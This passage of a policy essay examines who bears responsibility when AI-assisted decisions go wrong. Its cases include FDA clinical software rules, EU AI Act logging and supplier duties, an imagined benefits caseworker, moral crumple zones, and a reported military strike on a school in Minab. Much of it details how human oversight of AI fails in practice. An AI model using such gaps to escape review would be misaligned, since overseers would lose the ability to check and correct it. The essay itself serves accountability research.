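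A developer shouldn't treat a visible trace as proof that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Readers in Park and colleagues' study overlooked most missing steps, and full traces didn't raise scores in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested clinicians, but both add to the doubts. Links to the exact guideline passage and the patient's test result, with a list of missing data, would better support independent review.

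The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions are "time critical". Even when nothing is urgent, a doctor with 15 minutes per patient could not review a long trace.

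The criterion also depends on what the software is intended to do, which is easier to establish than whether doctors really review the advice. The FDA says that developers may need usability tests. These tests should include wrong recommendations and measure how often doctors accept them.

### Responsibility without access to the evidence

European and American rules are both based on the assumption that somebody can find out how the advice was produced. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. A single decision can involve a software supplier, a cloud company and a model developer, each with part of the record. Company systems often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or settings that shaped the result.

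The AI Act partly allows this gap, because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the model's developer returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, the office controls a copy it can't read. The developer usually isn't the provider of the benefits assistant, so Article 19 wouldn't require the developer to keep the readable version for the office.

Article 25 of the Act may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But no article requires a trace, so a supplier could argue that the provider doesn't need readable traces to comply. The duty also starts only in December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until then, the office has to negotiate access before it signs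 a contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

### How a record can blame the wrong person

Even a complete set of system logs can lead readers to blame the wrong person. The July notice was approved a minute after the caseworker opened the case, so anyone who reads only its log will conclude that she was careless.

Suppose her manager expected 120 notices in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. If checking the payroll data, the file and the call log takes 12 minutes, she could properly check only 40 notices, even without a break. The log also wouldn't show that "approve" was the default button, that rejections needed a supervisor's signature, or that nobody had given the assistant access to the call log. Other people made these choices, and none of them had to process the notices on 14 July.

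In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors, but years of automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

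Elish's argument is consistent with operators sometimes being at fault. If the caseworker remembered the March call and approved the notice anyway, her workload wouldn't fully excuse her. A rule that never held reviewers responsible would also weaken their reason to check. But holding her responsible doesn't necessarily reduce the office's responsibility. An investigation can find both that she made a mistake and that the office made such mistakes almost certain, provided it has evidence about other people's decisions as well as hers.

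| Who | What they decided | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | To approve this notice | What the screen showed, how long she spent, her stated reason |
| Manager | How many cases she handled and who had to sign rejections | Targets, queue length and staffing on that day |
| Team that set up the assistant | Which records it could search, its instructions and the default button | Dated versions of the settings, with names |
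| Head of the office | To use the assistant for repayment demands | Results of tests done beforehand, and the approval |
| Supplier | What to disclose about the system's limits | Documentation, warnings and notices of changes |

Most of this evidence applies to hundreds of cases, so the office can store it once and link each decision record to it. Queue length and review time change constantly, but software can log them automatically. The office should use these figures to examine its own workload as well as the caseworker's performance.

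### Whether human oversight deserves its place in the law

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people usually can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies shift responsibility onto front-line staff and give officials a reason to adopt flawed systems. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

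Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the proposal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, recommends this approach as a response to the Act's weaknesses.

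There is evidence that people can sometimes provide useful oversight. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a software fault had caused some calls to show wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their other information about each family probably helped. The result supports human oversight mainly where staff have their own evidence and can act on it.

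Institutional review has limits too. A committee that approves the assistant in January can't know about a phone call in March. The review could also become a formality, like the approvals it is meant to improve. Green's proposal works best as an addition to the caseworker's judgement. The office would have to use planted errors or past cases to show that its staff catch enough mistakes in the time they have. If it couldn't, it would have to change the process or stop using the assistant for repayment demands.

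From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first using them, and to describe their human oversight measures. But describing these measures doesn't show that they work.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The same problem of responsibility arises in war, with far worse consequences. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

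The cause of the strike has not been established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

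Amodei's statement shows how little a supplier may know about the use of its model. It doesn't settle who was responsible. A person could have approved a target after careful review, or signed off on one that nobody had time to check. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel and may have reviewed some targets long before, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

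The EU AI Act wouldn't help here, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Investigators would need a record showing which source identified the building as a target and how old that information was. The record should also show whether anyone had newer images or had raised a warning, and whether either reached the person who approved the strike. To assess AI's role, they would need to know which models ran, what users asked them, what they produced, and whether that output changed the target list or its order. For the approval itself, they would need to know what the screen showed, how long the review took, how many other targets were waiting, and whether the reviewer could delay the strike without penalty.

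A reasoning trace, if one exists, could help investigators find out whether a model had noted the age of the intelligence, but not whether a person read that note or had the power to act on it. Much of this record would have to stay secret, but investigators independent of the units involved should have access to it, and a copy should be stored where those units can't alter it.
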